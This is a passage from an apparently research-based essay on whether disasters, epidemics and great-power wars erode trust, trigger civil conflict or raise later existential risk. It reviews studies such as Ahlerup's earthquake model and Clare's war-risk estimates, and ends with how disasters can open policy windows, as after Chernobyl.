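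Results from other countries vary. In the UK, *Longitudinal Study Shows Decline of Trust in Politicians During Covid-19* (Weinberg) found that trust fell during the pandemic. *Post-Pandemic Surges in Public Trust in the United Kingdom* (Rose, Reid and colleagues, 2025) reported that trust rose between surveys in 2022 and 2023, but it had no pre-pandemic survey to show whether trust had fully recovered. In the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, *Behavioral insights during the COVID-19 pandemic* found little change in trust in institutions over five rounds of surveys.

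Social trust seems to have recovered quickly in at least one rich country, Switzerland. The Swiss Household Panel asks people to rate their trust in others from 0 to 10. The average was 6.3 before the pandemic, 5.8 in a special survey in May and June 2020, and 6.3 again in the regular survey that started in late August. The dip may partly reflect the question's wording, which offers "you can't be too careful" as the alternative to trusting people. During an epidemic, respondents could have taken that phrase as advice about hygiene.

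Switzerland may not be typical. *The disproportionate toll of the COVID-19 pandemic on social trust* compared trust in neighbours across 94 countries between 2018 and 2020 and found that it fell more in low- and middle-income countries. The data end in the pandemic's first year, so we can't tell whether those losses were as brief as the Swiss one.

### What decides whether trust rises or falls?

The best-supported explanation is the quality of the government's response. It fits the larger losses of trust under weak governments and the gains in parts of West Africa where the response to Ebola was good. It could also explain why many governments gained trust early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when they seemed to be acting decisively, and lost some of it later. Zoch and Wamsler could only partly test this in Germany, where local infection rates and restrictions explained little of the initial rise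 in trust and somewhat more of the later decline.

But a bad response need not damage social trust. For *Trust in the time of coronavirus*, Aassve, Capezzone and colleagues surveyed about 1,000 Americans three times during the pandemic and asked whom they held responsible. Their analysis, which included an experiment that gave people information about the crisis, found that negative views of how it was managed lowered political trust but raised social trust. The change was greatest among the government's supporters. In Switzerland, by contrast, people who thought the government had handled the crisis badly were more likely to lose trust in others.

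Blame is much more dangerous when it falls on a minority. During the Black Death, many European towns accused Jews of causing the plague and attacked them. *Negative shocks and mass persecutions* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) found that the plague made persecution more likely overall, but that towns with higher mortality were less likely to persecute Jews. The paper's explanation is that survivors in the worst-hit towns had more to lose economically from killing or expelling people whose work they needed. Persecution also varied with how willing people were to believe conspiracy theories about Jews. So worse disasters don't always produce worse behaviour, though self-interest would do little to protect a minority that the majority didn't think it needed.

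Fear of contagion may raise trust in political institutions while lowering trust in other people. *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic* (2021), which used a Dutch survey from March 2020, argues that rising infections rather than the lockdown led people to rally behind political institutions. *The perceived COVID-19 pandemic risk and mental distress in China* describes a loss of trust in other people as a form of self-protection, since anyone might carry the disease. *Wind of Change?* reports a 2020 experiment that reminded randomly chosen people in four European countries of the crisis before asking about their attitudes. The reminder reduced both kinds of trust, but mostly because of economic anxiety rather than health concerns. The effect appeared within minutes of the reminder and may not last.

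All the events with survey evidence are much smaller than the catastrophes that matter most for long-run risk. A disaster that killed a billion people would kill about 125 in every 1,000 people worldwide. The countries in the 1918 study lost 7.4 per 1,000 on average, and the worst-hit lost 20.6. If each death per 1,000 reduced trust by 1.4 percentage points, 125 deaths per 1,000 would reduce it by 175 points, which is impossible, so the estimate can't be extrapolated to a disaster that large.

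The Black Death killed on that scale, but the evidence from it concerns persecution in medieval towns, not trust in modern states. A modern catastrophe that large would badly damage the governments responding to it. If weak governments lose more trust after small epidemics because they respond badly, that is some reason to expect political trust to fall after a much larger disaster.

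## Do epidemics and natural disasters cause civil conflict?

Distrust of government would do far more damage if it led to fighting. A civil war takes money and attention away from other dangers, and in a country with nuclear weapons it could put those weapons at risk. Researchers who have compared worldwide records of disasters and civil wars still disagree about whether disasters make civil war more or less likely.

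### Why a disaster could bring war or peace

Disasters can give people a reason to fight. *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (Ide, 2019) reviewed 60 studies and found that grievances often grow when people think the government failed to protect them or gave another group more relief. In 1970 a cyclone killed around 300,000 people in East Pakistan, and anger at the government's neglect strengthened the movement that created Bangladesh.

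Disasters can also make it easier to fight. Armed groups benefit when people have lost their livelihoods or when soldiers can't reach a region. After the 2010 floods in Pakistan, radical Islamist movements delivered relief fairly successfully and found it easier to attract members.

Disaster sociology predicts the opposite, that disasters reduce conflict. During the Cold War, the US government wanted to know how people would behave after a nuclear attack, so researchers studied natural disasters. According to Science Norway's *Natural disasters ease conflicts*, they conducted some 16,000 interviews about 144 disasters and found that people mostly behaved rationally and kindly. Conflict may also fall because the chaos after a disaster makes fighting too hard. In that case, people needn't have become friendlier, so there is less reason to expect the peace to last.

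### The cross-country dispute

In *Natural Disasters and the Risk of Violent Civil Conflict*, Nel and Righarts (2008) used data on 187 countries and other political units from 1950 to 2000 and found that disasters raised the risk of civil conflict in the short and medium term. The effect was concentrated in low- and middle-income countries with considerable inequality, slow growth and regimes that mixed democratic and authoritarian features. Ahlerup (2009) notes in *Earthquakes and Civil War* that the risk of a new conflict was twice as high after an earthquake or volcanic eruption.

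A 2007 study by Brancati, which Ahlerup re-examined, also found that earthquakes made civil war more likely, especially strong ones in densely populated areas. Brancati attributed this to survivors competing for scarce resources.

Slettebak (2012), in *Don't Blame the Weather! Climate-Related Natural Disasters and Civil Conflict*, found instead that countries that had suffered storms, floods or droughts faced a lower risk of civil war breaking out. He added nearly 8,000 of these disasters to an existing statistical model of civil war that accounted for other causes. Droughts reduced the risk most. In his doctoral thesis, *Climate Change, Natural Disasters, and the Risk of Violent Conflict*, he also looked within India and Indonesia, where he thought violence after disasters was particularly likely. None of the thesis's four analyses found that disasters increased violence.

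*Contention, Cooperation, and Context* (Canavan and Ide, 2024) reviewed research published between 2000 and 2022. Of the studies reviewed, 55% found that disasters increased the risk of conflict and 23% found that they reduced it. Support for an increase was particularly strong for low-intensity conflict. These percentages are only a rough guide to whether disasters cause conflict, because the studies differ in quality and in what they measure.

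Even the larger estimates imply that disasters rarely cause civil wars. In Ahlerup's data, a country without an earthquake had about a 2% chance of a new civil war in a given year. If a disaster doubles that chance, 50 disasters would cause about one additional war.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how disasters are recorded. Many researchers use the EM-DAT database, which includes an event if, for example, it killed at least ten people or the government declared an emergency. The same storm kills more people in a poor country, so it is more likely to be recorded there, and poor countries also have more civil wars. Countries with large populations tend to record more disasters and more civil wars too. A study that doesn't fully account for differences in wealth and population could find a link even if disasters have no effect on war.

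War can also affect the records directly. Ahlerup found that the database reports more disaster victims in countries that had a conflict the year before, and a UN study found that fighting had caused some of the deaths recorded under drought. Earthquake magnitudes avoid this problem, since seismologists measure them and no war can cause a large earthquake.

However, the two earthquake studies disagree about strong earthquakes, even though they use the same seismological catalogue. Ahlerup explains why the effect might reverse with a model in which rebels pay their fighters what they could have earned in ordinary work. If the rebels have a sum *R* to spend, the ordinary wage is *w*, and an earthquake destroys a share *d* of the country's usable capital, then:

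largest affordable rebel army = *R* / ((1 − *d*) × *w*)

If the earthquake destroys 20% of capital, wages fall by 20% and the same money hires 25% more fighters. But the rebels are fighting for the government's tax revenue, and the government can't tax away the income people need to survive. Suppose workers earn 100 each and need 40 to survive, so the government can collect at most 60 from each. Destroying 20% of capital reduces this to 40, and destroying 60% leaves nothing to collect. The model therefore predicts more war after moderate disasters and less after very destructive ones.

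Ahlerup's estimates for 1964 to 2001 fit this prediction. Ahlerup counts any conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year as a civil war.

| Earthquakes during the year | Chance that the country has a civil war | Chance that a new civil war starts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 2.1% |
| Four of magnitude 6.0 | 11.4% | 4.5% |
| Three of magnitude 6.0 and one of 7.5 | 4.1% | 0.1% |

An earthquake of magnitude 7 or more also raised the chance that an existing war would end that year, from 20.0% to 35.3%. Nel and Righarts studied only the start of conflicts, so they couldn't have detected this effect.

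Brancati rated each country's strongest earthquake of the year from 1 to 3, and found more conflict at higher ratings. Ahlerup points out that twelve times as many cases were rated 1 as were rated 3, so the common, weaker earthquakes dominated the result. With a separate indicator for each rating, Brancati's data suggested that the strongest earthquakes reduced conflict, but the effect wasn't statistically significant.

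This is a good criticism of Brancati's claim about strong earthquakes, but the evidence that they bring peace is thin. Only 38 country-years had an earthquake of magnitude 7.5 or more. No new war started in any of them, but at the ordinary rate of 2.1% we would expect only 0.8 new wars, with a 45% chance of none. The finding about wars ending also disappeared when Ahlerup compared each country only with itself over time.

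Slettebak's and Brancati's findings may be partly compatible, because Slettebak studied weather-related disasters and Brancati studied earthquakes, which can affect an economy differently. Many later studies have looked for conditions under which disasters lead to war. *Armed-conflict risks enhanced by climate-related disasters in ethnically fractionalized countries* (2017) found a higher risk of war after disasters in ethnically divided countries, but no sign that disasters triggered wars directly.

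Researchers also disagree about whether motive or opportunity matters more. Canavan and Ide found most support for relative deprivation, the idea that people fight because they feel worse off than others, but the case studies in *Multi-method evidence for when and how climate-related disasters contribute to armed conflict* pointed to better opportunities for armed groups. Both could be right, since angry people can riot without much organisation, whereas a civil war needs an armed group that can recruit and supply its fighters.

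### Would an epidemic have the same effect?

We can't learn much about epidemics from this dispute. Nel and Righarts counted epidemics as disasters but found the highest overall risk after sudden geological and climatic events. The other studies deal mainly with earthquakes and weather.

An epidemic kills people but leaves buildings and machines intact. If it kills a large share of workers, the survivors may earn more, as they did in Western Europe after the Black Death. In Ahlerup's model, higher wages would make rebels more expensive to hire. A milder epidemic could make them cheaper to hire, because closures and lost trade reduce incomes without making labour scarce.

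The danger of infection could discourage protests and make it harder to keep an army in the field, but quarantines and curfews bring governments into conflict with people who have done nothing wrong. Germans' trust in the police fell after COVID-19 and stayed lower, which suggests that this can cause resentment even in a stable country, though resentment is far from rebellion. Epidemics can also lead to violence that a study counting only battles between governments and rebels would leave out, such as the attacks on Jews during the Black Death.

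### Aceh and Sri Lanka after the 2004 tsunami

The Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 hit two places with long separatist wars, the Indonesian province of Aceh and Sri Lanka. It killed about 168,000 people in Indonesia, where Aceh suffered most, and over 30,000 in Sri Lanka. The Indonesian government and the Acehnese rebels reached a permanent settlement the following year. In Sri Lanka the conflict eased at first and then grew worse.

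Ahlerup noticed that peace came where the destruction was greater, as the model predicts. But the two wars were at different stages before the tsunami struck. In Aceh, peace talks were under way, both sides were tired of fighting, and an Indonesian offensive begun in 2003 had weakened the rebels. Sri Lanka had had a ceasefire since 2002, but negotiations had stalled, and the rebel Tamil Tigers still governed territory and had their own army and navy.

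Aid had different effects in Aceh and Sri Lanka. Ide recounts that the tsunami brought Aceh sympathy from the rest of Indonesia, large sums of money and foreign pressure to settle the conflict. In Sri Lanka, the regions that received more reconstruction money had more violence in later years, partly because the Tigers had an incentive to capture those regions and loot the money. Aid also strained the peace process in Aceh, because tsunami victims received generous help while survivors of the war received very little.

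In slides on his book *Catastrophes, Confrontations, and Constraints*, Ide argues that disasters intensify a conflict when they benefit one side, and calm it when they weaken one side but the other can't exploit that weakness. In Indonesia, for example, foreign attention may have made it harder for the army to exploit the rebels' losses. Zhao found that violence after disasters in the Philippines depended on which side had controlled the territory beforehand.

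The two cases differ in too many ways for us to know which difference was decisive. The talks in Aceh might have succeeded without the tsunami, so the disaster probably sped up a settlement that both sides already had reasons to want.

### When does a weak state turn a shock into violence?

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, enforce law and carry out its policies. According to New Security Beat's summary, Nel and Righarts explain the violence by arguing that a disaster can reduce state capacity just when people need more from the government. Ahlerup doubts that this explains rebellion, because rebels lose roads and supplies too, and a government can usually bring in troops from areas the disaster missed.

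Ahlerup tested this indirectly, using low infant mortality and high population density as signs that the state was present. Moderate earthquakes were no more dangerous where these signs were absent. But the measures are crude, and in the conclusion Ahlerup describes the effects as stronger where the state is weak, so the test is largely inconclusive.

Moving troops to a disaster area also leaves other places exposed. Ide cites research by Nardulli and colleagues, who found that sudden disasters raised the risk of unrest, more so outside the disaster area than inside it. Without reserves, a government has to choose between helping the victims and guarding the rest of the country.

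A country's existing weaknesses seem most dangerous when some people there are already prepared to fight. A disaster can lead to violence in many ways in a poor country that excludes an ethnic group from power and has an active rebel movement. In a country with none of these problems, even a badly handled disaster is more likely to end in protests or a change of government than in civil conflict.

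A capable state can also prevent violence through repression. After an earthquake struck Cairo in 1992, Islamic groups delivered aid faster than the government, and the government responded by freezing their funds and arresting people. Ide reports that large statistical studies have found more state repression after disasters. A country that avoids civil war after a disaster may therefore still undergo some of the authoritarian drift that Beckstead feared.

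### A shock that hits every state at once

A global catastrophe would remove much of the help that limited the harm from past disasters. Governments would have no unaffected provinces to draw on, and foreign donors and mediators would be busy at home. Rebels would also have less foreign aid to steal, but this benefit seems small by comparison. The cross-country studies can't measure the loss of help because they mostly compare countries that suffered a disaster with countries that didn't, so they probably underestimate the risk of conflict after a global catastrophe.

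El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that changes rainfall across much of the world, is a closer comparison. Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War* describes a study of conflicts from 1950 to 2023, which found that the risk of armed conflict was generally higher during El Niño than during its opposite, La Niña. The risk came mainly from droughts and rose only after they passed a certain severity, though this pattern depended on the size of the areas studied. If such thresholds are common, we can't infer much about large shocks from the mild effects of small ones. Justin Mankin, a co-author, stressed that political, economic and demographic conditions matter far more than climate. El Niño also leaves many countries able to export food and send aid, which a global catastrophe might not.

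After a sufficiently destructive catastrophe, starving people would have good reason to fight over food and farmland. Ahlerup's model might suggest that nothing would be left worth fighting over, but it counts only tax revenue as the prize. The earthquakes that seemed to reduce war also left most of each country intact, so their effects may not carry over to a much more destructive catastrophe.

A global shock could also last much longer. *Climate and Conflict* (2025), the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's review of recent research, found many studies of short-term climate fluctuations but only a few of long-term changes. The International Growth Centre warns that violence may begin far from a shock and long after it, because armed groups need time to recruit and organise.

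The countries most likely to fall into civil war would be those that are already poor and divided. Canavan and Ide found that almost all of the research is about Africa and Asia, so it is harder to say what would happen in rich countries with strong institutions. The research does include India and Pakistan, which both have nuclear weapons. Ide also thinks disasters are unlikely to cause wars between states, but he based this on disasters that left most of the world unharmed.

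## Does war between great powers raise later existential risk?

Great powers are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them. In a war between them, unlike in an earthquake or an epidemic, the governments that have to cooperate against most other dangers would be fighting each other. They would also have urgent reasons to invent new weapons. But some past wars left stronger states behind, and World War II, the deadliest, led to the United Nations.

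### Did past wars strengthen states?

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European states grew largely out of preparations for war. Armies cost money, so rulers who wanted to win had to build tax offices, find lenders and subdue local lords who might resist. These institutions stayed in place after the fighting stopped, and rulers who didn't build them tended to lose territory to those who did. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) lists Tilly among many scholars who thought that war had sometimes turned chiefdoms into states and made existing states stronger.

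War can increase state capacity while it lasts. At the height of the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union devoted about three-quarters of their economies to the war effort, whereas in 2022 every great power spent less than a tenth on its military. A government that kept even part of that capacity in peacetime could respond much faster to a pandemic.

However, Tilly's argument describes the states that survived. Many others disappeared, so looking only at survivors makes war seem better for a typical state than it was. The process also took centuries of wars that left most of the winner's towns and taxpayers unharmed, whereas a nuclear war could destroy both sides' institutions in a day.

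Greater state capacity doesn't necessarily make the world safer either. The Soviet Union came out of the war able to direct enormous resources, and it used some of them for its secret biological weapons programme. War can also reduce public trust in a government while increasing its power. In Grosjean's survey of nearly 39,000 people in 35 countries, mostly in Europe and the former Soviet Union, people whose families had suffered in war trusted central government less.

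### Does war make people more cooperative?

Bauer and colleagues reanalysed data from 16 studies of people who had lived through war. Those who had experienced more violence later joined more local groups, took on more leadership roles and behaved more generously in experiments. The effect didn't fade with time.

Some of the best evidence comes from Sierra Leone, which had a civil war from 1991 to 2002. Bellows and Miguel surveyed more than 10,000 households there three to five years after the war, and 44% of respondents had lost a member of their household. People whose households had suffered directly were 6.5 percentage points more likely to attend community meetings and 2.6 points more likely to vote.

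But this cooperation seems to extend only to people's own group. In another study in Sierra Leone, researchers asked people to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Victims of violence were less selfish than other people by 23 percentage points when the partner came from their own village, but there was no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant village. Young street footballers who had seen more of the war were more generous to their teammates but not to their opponents, and were more likely to get a yellow or red card. Georgian children more affected by the 2008 war with Russia were fairer to their classmates, but not to outsiders.

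Tajikistan's civil war often set neighbours against each other. In an experiment there, victims trusted fellow villagers less than non-victims did, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. Victims still joined more local groups, perhaps because they could choose whom to meet.

Bauer and colleagues called the difference between insiders and outsiders "somewhat speculative" because few studies had measured it. The evidence is now much stronger. Barceló (2025), in *Attitudinal and Behavioral Legacies of Wartime Violence*, combined original data from 172 studies covering more than 50 countries. Victims took part in more social groups, although this may be inflated because small studies with positive findings were more likely to be published. They were no more trusting, altruistic or likely to vote. They were consistently more hostile to their former enemies and more attached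 to their own side, and this didn't depend on how long ago the war had ended.

As FREE Policy Briefs (2025) points out, most of these studies compare victims with people who also lived through the conflict. Like the Gallup study of epidemics, they miss any change that affected everyone. Attackers may also target prominent families who were already active in their communities.

A natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers determine who is exposed to violence, avoids some of these problems. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* used one to study Turkish conscripts and concluded that violence alone made them favour their own group but didn't make them more cooperative.

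Existential risk depends heavily on whether rival states can cooperate. A war that made Americans kinder to each other but more hostile to the Chinese would do little to help the two countries agree to a biological weapons treaty. Bauer and colleagues warned that local cohesion does not necessarily promote broader peace.

Public hostility doesn't fully determine what governments do, though. By 1952 France and West Germany were partners in the European Coal and Steel Community, while the United States and the Soviet Union, which had fought on the same side, were enemies. Relations after a great-power war may depend more on the settlement and the new balance of power than on how the victims feel.

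### The Second World War as a mixed case

In 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, a profile for people choosing a career, Stephen Clare describes how different the world was after the Second World War. Fascists had controlled several of the most powerful countries. A wave of democratisation followed the Allied victory, and the share of countries that are democracies has risen from under 10% in 1945 to about half. Democracies have almost never gone to war with each other. The victors also founded the United Nations, which gives hostile governments a place to negotiate. Research by Russett and Oneal suggests that countries in the same international organisations have fewer military disputes, although trade and democracy seem to matter more.

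The war also produced the atomic bomb and left two rival superpowers. Their arms race raised the number of nuclear warheads from about 300 in 1950 to its Cold War peak. Arms control and the end of the Cold War have since helped reduce the number to around 10,000, still over 30 times the 1950 number. The Soviet Union also kept developing biological weapons for years after signing the 1972 treaty banning them, and accidental releases killed dozens of people.

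The benefits depended on who won. If the Axis powers had won, they would presumably not have founded an organisation based on human rights, but they would still have wanted nuclear weapons. We also can't attribute all of the nuclear danger to the war. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, so somebody would probably have built a bomb eventually, though perhaps later and with less urgency.

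It is hard to say whether the Second World War raised existential risk overall, partly because nuclear weapons, its most visible harm, may not be its most important one. 80,000 Hours puts the direct existential risk from nuclear weapons at about 0.01% over the next century, while Ord puts the total from all risks at about 16.7%. If the institutions created after 1945 lowered that total by a hundredth, they would remove 0.17 percentage points, or 17 times the direct nuclear risk. If the rivalry that followed the war made governments a hundredth worse at handling every danger, it would add about as much, but nobody has measured either effect.

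### Clare's estimate of the chance of war

Clare published a more detailed model in 2022, based mostly on his work at Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving. The model covers the United States, China, India and Russia. He estimated about a 35% chance of a serious, direct conflict between great powers by 2100 and about a 10% chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War. He put the chance of an existential disaster due to great-power war at 1–2%, close to Ord's figure for the same risk factor.

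In a follow-up, Clare estimated the chance of war from the historical record of about two great-power wars per century, which implies a yearly risk of 2%. If that risk had never changed, the chance of having no such war in the 77 years after 1945 would have been 0.98^77, or 21%. The absence of such a war is therefore somewhat surprising, but not enough to show that the risk has fallen.

In *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller found no clear long-term decline in several measures of conflict. Other scholars think nuclear deterrence, trade and international institutions have made peace more durable. Democracy can't explain why the Cold War never became a direct war, because the Soviet Union wasn't a democracy.

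Clare gave 65% credence to a constant risk and 35% to a durable peace, in which the yearly risk is 80% lower, or 0.4%. Under durable peace, the chance of 77 years without a great-power war is 73%, about three and a half times as high as under constant risk. Updating on the peace so far therefore reverses the two weights, and the chance of war in the following 77 years is:

0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% = 45%

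Clare's result would have been 55% if he had started with 80% credence in constant risk, and 35% if he had started with 40%.

One of Clare's readers pointed out a weakness in the war data behind Braumoeller's result. The data starts in 1816, and for the early period it counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic missions in Britain and France. This leaves 23 states in 1816, almost all European, and Europe was then unusually peaceful. Another dataset counts 135. The true global rate of war in the early 19th century was probably higher than in Braumoeller's data, which would make a later decline more plausible.

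### From war to existential catastrophe

Clare divides the ways that great-power rivalry could cause an existential catastrophe into tension without war, war itself, and weakness after a war.

Tension makes it harder for countries to cooperate. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, its delegation reportedly hampered efforts to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. The same year, China withdrew from climate talks with the United States in protest over Taiwan. Tension also encourages states to develop dangerous technology quickly. 80,000 Hours gives AI as a leading example, because a country that fears falling behind may neglect safety or even attack its rival first.

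But tension could reduce some risks. States that distrust each other may invest more in defences. They are also less likely to copy each other's policies, so a single mistake is less likely to affect the whole world. Clare was so unsure which effects were larger that he left tension out of his calculations.

A war could cause a catastrophe directly through nuclear weapons, but only if a large exchange put enough smoke into the atmosphere to cause a severe nuclear winter and that winter threatened civilisation itself. Rodriguez estimated an 11% chance that an exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a severe nuclear winter. Clare suggested lowering this to perhaps 5%, because the research on nuclear winter is controversial.

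He was much more worried about weapons that nobody has invented yet. The historian Ian Morris guessed that the West's capacity to make war grew 50-fold during the 20th century, and the United States, China and Russia were together spending about $100 billion a year on military research. Clare gave these rough probabilities for the rest of the century:

| Step | Without a great-power war | With a great-power war |
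|---|---|---|
| Someone develops transformative new weapons | Over 50% | Over 50% |
| Someone deploys them, deliberately or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

A rough combined estimate uses 50% for the first step and the middle of each range for the others. The chance of catastrophe is then about 0.7% without a war and 3.2% with one. If the chance of war is 35%, the overall chance is about 1.5%, which is in the middle of Clare's range. His own model uses whole distributions, but over 99% of the risk in it also comes from future weapons.

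The result depends heavily on the inputs. The total is 0.03% with the lowest figure in every range and 4.5% with the highest. Clare said he expected more research to change some of his probabilities by a factor of ten.

This calculation also includes catastrophes that happen without a war. Ord's measure would compare the total with the risk of about 0.7% that would remain if war were impossible. On these figures, the possibility of war contributes about 0.9 percentage points.

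### Risk after a war that humanity survives

Most of those 0.9 points come from weapons that would destroy humanity during the war, so the figure doesn't show whether surviving a war would leave humanity in more danger afterwards. Clare considered two ways it could, and gave each a chance of about one in 10,000 if a war occurs.

The winner of a war could make its political system or values permanent, an outcome called lock-in. Clare assumed a 1% chance that a war leads to a totalitarian takeover of the world and a 1% chance that such a regime becomes permanent. Permanence is a demanding condition because it allows no variation in values anywhere on Earth and no hope of any in future.

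A great-power war could also raise later existential risk by leaving humanity vulnerable to a second disaster. Clare thought few wars would be large enough to leave humanity extremely vulnerable without killing everyone. He also expected civilisation to recover quickly. Western Europe recovered from the Second World War within years, and Miguel and Roland found no lasting difference in poverty or population density between the parts of Vietnam that the United States bombed heavily and the parts it didn't. Recovery from a much larger war would take longer, but Clare expected it to take decades or centuries rather than millennia.

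Together these add only 0.02 percentage points to existential risk if a war happens. A fairly small change in how well governments cope with other dangers would matter much more. If a war raised the total existential hazard by 10% for 20 years, starting from Ord's 0.18% a year, it would add about 0.3 points, or 15 times as much. If the war instead frightened governments into cooperating and so lowered the hazard by 10% for the same period, it would reduce the risk by about 0.3 points.

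The model's figure for later risk is low mainly because the model leaves out the effects that most concerned Beckstead, such as worse cooperation and less careful leaders. Clare omitted tension because he didn't know whether its net effect was good or bad. That is reasonable, but it means we can't use the model to determine whether a survivable war raises or lowers later existential risk.

A critic made a related objection to Clare's estimate for a second disaster. The estimate relied on Rodriguez's finding that even a very small group of survivors would probably avoid extinction, but that finding didn't cover a second catastrophe. The critic thought the greatest danger after a war was that humanity would face crucial decisions, for example about new technology, while its institutions were still in disarray. Even recovering within a century would do little to reduce that danger if the decisions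 had to be made before then.

Clare replied that he had assumed the most important decisions would wait until civilisation recovered, and that this assumption now seemed questionable. He also shared the critic's sense that smaller catastrophes make the long-term future worse, though neither could fully explain why. I think the critic is right about the gap in the model. It is harder to establish that these decisions would go worse after a war, and the evidence on hostility between former enemies supports that claim only indirectly.

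### Other objections

Several of the academics Clare consulted disliked the model, pointing out that it has no feedback loops. For instance, new weapons can increase tension, which can lead to more new weapons. The table has the same problem, since it gives the same probability of new weapons whether or not there is a war. The Second World War suggests that a major war can speed up weapons development considerably.

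The model also leaves out important actors. A smaller state could develop a weapon of mass destruction, or a regional conflict could draw in the great powers, as the Balkan crisis did in 1914. Clare left these out mainly for practical reasons, but if most of the risk comes from future weapons, the countries that can build them may matter more than those with the largest armies.

Another reader was surprised that Clare said so little about deterrence. Most states don't want a weapon that would kill everyone, including their own citizens. But a state might build one to deter attacks, and the most convincing threat is a system that really would destroy the world. Such a weapon would make war less likely but much worse if it happened.

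Clare himself noted that reducing the chance of war could have a downside. If a country that cares about the long-term future cuts its military budget, tension may fall, but a worse country is more likely to win if war comes anyway. Before the Second World War, more British and American military spending would have improved the chance of defeating Hitler, even if it had also made war more likely.

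In the model, who wins the war hardly matters because lock-in is so improbable. But suppose a war has a 10% chance of leading to a global takeover, and a takeover has a 10% chance of becoming permanent. The chance of lock-in after a war would then be 1%, a hundred times Clare's figure. With a 35% chance of war, lock-in would account for 0.35 percentage points of existential risk by 2100, and who wins would matter a lot.

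### Newer estimates

In his later profile for 80,000 Hours, Clare put the chance of a great-power war by 2050 at about one in three. This is more pessimistic than his 2022 estimate because it covers a much shorter period. Other forecasters give lower figures, although they define the event differently.

| Forecast | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clare, 2022 model | Serious direct conflict between great powers | To 2100 | 35% |
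| Clare, 2022 follow-up | Any great-power war | To 2100 | 45% |
| Samotsvety, a group of forecasters | Direct great-power conflict | This century | 23.5% |
| 80,000 Hours | Any great-power war | To 2050 | About 33% |
| Metaculus, a forecasting site, March 2023 | World war with over 10 million deaths | To 2050 | 20% |

Forecasters also gave fairly high chances of war between particular pairs of countries. In June 2023, they gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, and a 20% chance of a war between the United States and Russia with at least 1,000 battle deaths before 2050.

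Researchers disagree more about how likely a war is to kill everyone. In data on 95 wars between states since 1816, the median war had 8,000 battle deaths, but a few very large wars raised the average to 334,000. Braumoeller fitted a curve called a power law to such data. The curve implies that any given war has at least a one in 3,300 chance of causing human extinction. Clare doubled this chance to allow for civilian deaths, halved the result for the durable-peace case, and multiplied by the number of wars he expected. This gave a chance of just under 1% that war would cause human extinction by 2100.

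In *How bad could a war get?*, Clare and Martin (2022) call this a simple, rough estimate. A war that killed everyone would be over 100 times larger than the Second World War, so the estimate extends the curve far beyond the evidence. Very large events are often rarer than a power law predicts, and Clare later agreed that the method probably overestimates the risk by quite a bit. The Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of an extinction-level war at 0.1%.

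The 80,000 Hours profile gives a range of 0.025% to 1%. To get the lower figure, Clare assigned 0.005% to each of five dangers, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons and conventional war. He then guessed that smaller wars might do about as much expected damage to the long-term future by changing which countries and values are influential. Including that damage doubles the range to 0.05% to 2% this century, excluding any effect of worse cooperation on other risks.

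In the 2022 model, lock-in and a second disaster made up less than 1% of the risk. Attributing about half of the total risk to these longer-term changes is a big revision, but Clare called that estimate little more than a guess and thought their effects were much more ambiguous than those of extinction.

The disagreement about the chance of war has a relatively small effect on the total risk. Using the middle of each range in the weapons table, raising the chance of war from 23.5% to 55% increases the total risk from about 1.3% to 2.1%. Changing the probabilities for weapons that don't exist yet can change the total risk by a factor of more than 100.

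## When does a disaster lead to lasting safeguards?

Governments signed the United Nations Charter in June 1945, before the Second World War had ended. They could move that quickly because diplomats from the main Allied powers had drafted much of it the year before. After COVID-19, governments adopted a pandemic treaty only in 2025, and in late 2026 no country could yet sign it. A theory from political science about why only some disasters lead to new policy explains much of this difference.

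### How a disaster becomes policy

A focusing event is a sudden, visible event that moves a problem up the political agenda. The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the idea, and Thomas Birkland has done the most to test it. In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared the political aftermath of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In a later workshop paper, Birkland argued that Kingdon's original notion was too broad, and preferred to reserve the term for sudden, unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda.

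In Kingdon's theory, policy changes only when people are worried about a problem, a workable proposal exists and politicians have a motive to adopt it, all at the same time. He called such a moment a policy window. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that somebody may need to prepare the proposal in advance, because attention often moves on before anyone can work one out. Many windows open, but most close without a change in policy. If each of the three conditions held half the time, independently of the others, all three would hold together only one-eighth of the time.

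The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 shows how a disaster can open a window for legislation. Congress had argued over oil-spill liability for well over a decade without passing a comprehensive law. It passed one 17 months after the spill, using bills that were already in circulation.

Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that the effects of a disaster depend on its type and on which experts and interest groups work on the problem. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for safer buildings, so an earthquake gave them a chance to advance their proposals. Fewer such advocates worked on hurricanes, and debate after a hurricane was more likely to be about relief for the victims.

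Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) separates getting an idea onto the agenda from getting it adopted. To reduce existential risk, a safeguard also has to last, and ideally it should work against other kinds of danger.

### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity before the Soviet announcement. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries and one on helping each other after an accident. The reporting convention took effect a month later.

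International law is rarely made this quickly. The International Atomic Energy Agency had already written voluntary guidelines on both subjects after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, so negotiators mostly had to make an existing text binding. The Soviet Union also wanted to repair its reputation, and the duties were light, since a state only had to share information about an accident that its neighbours would probably detect anyway.

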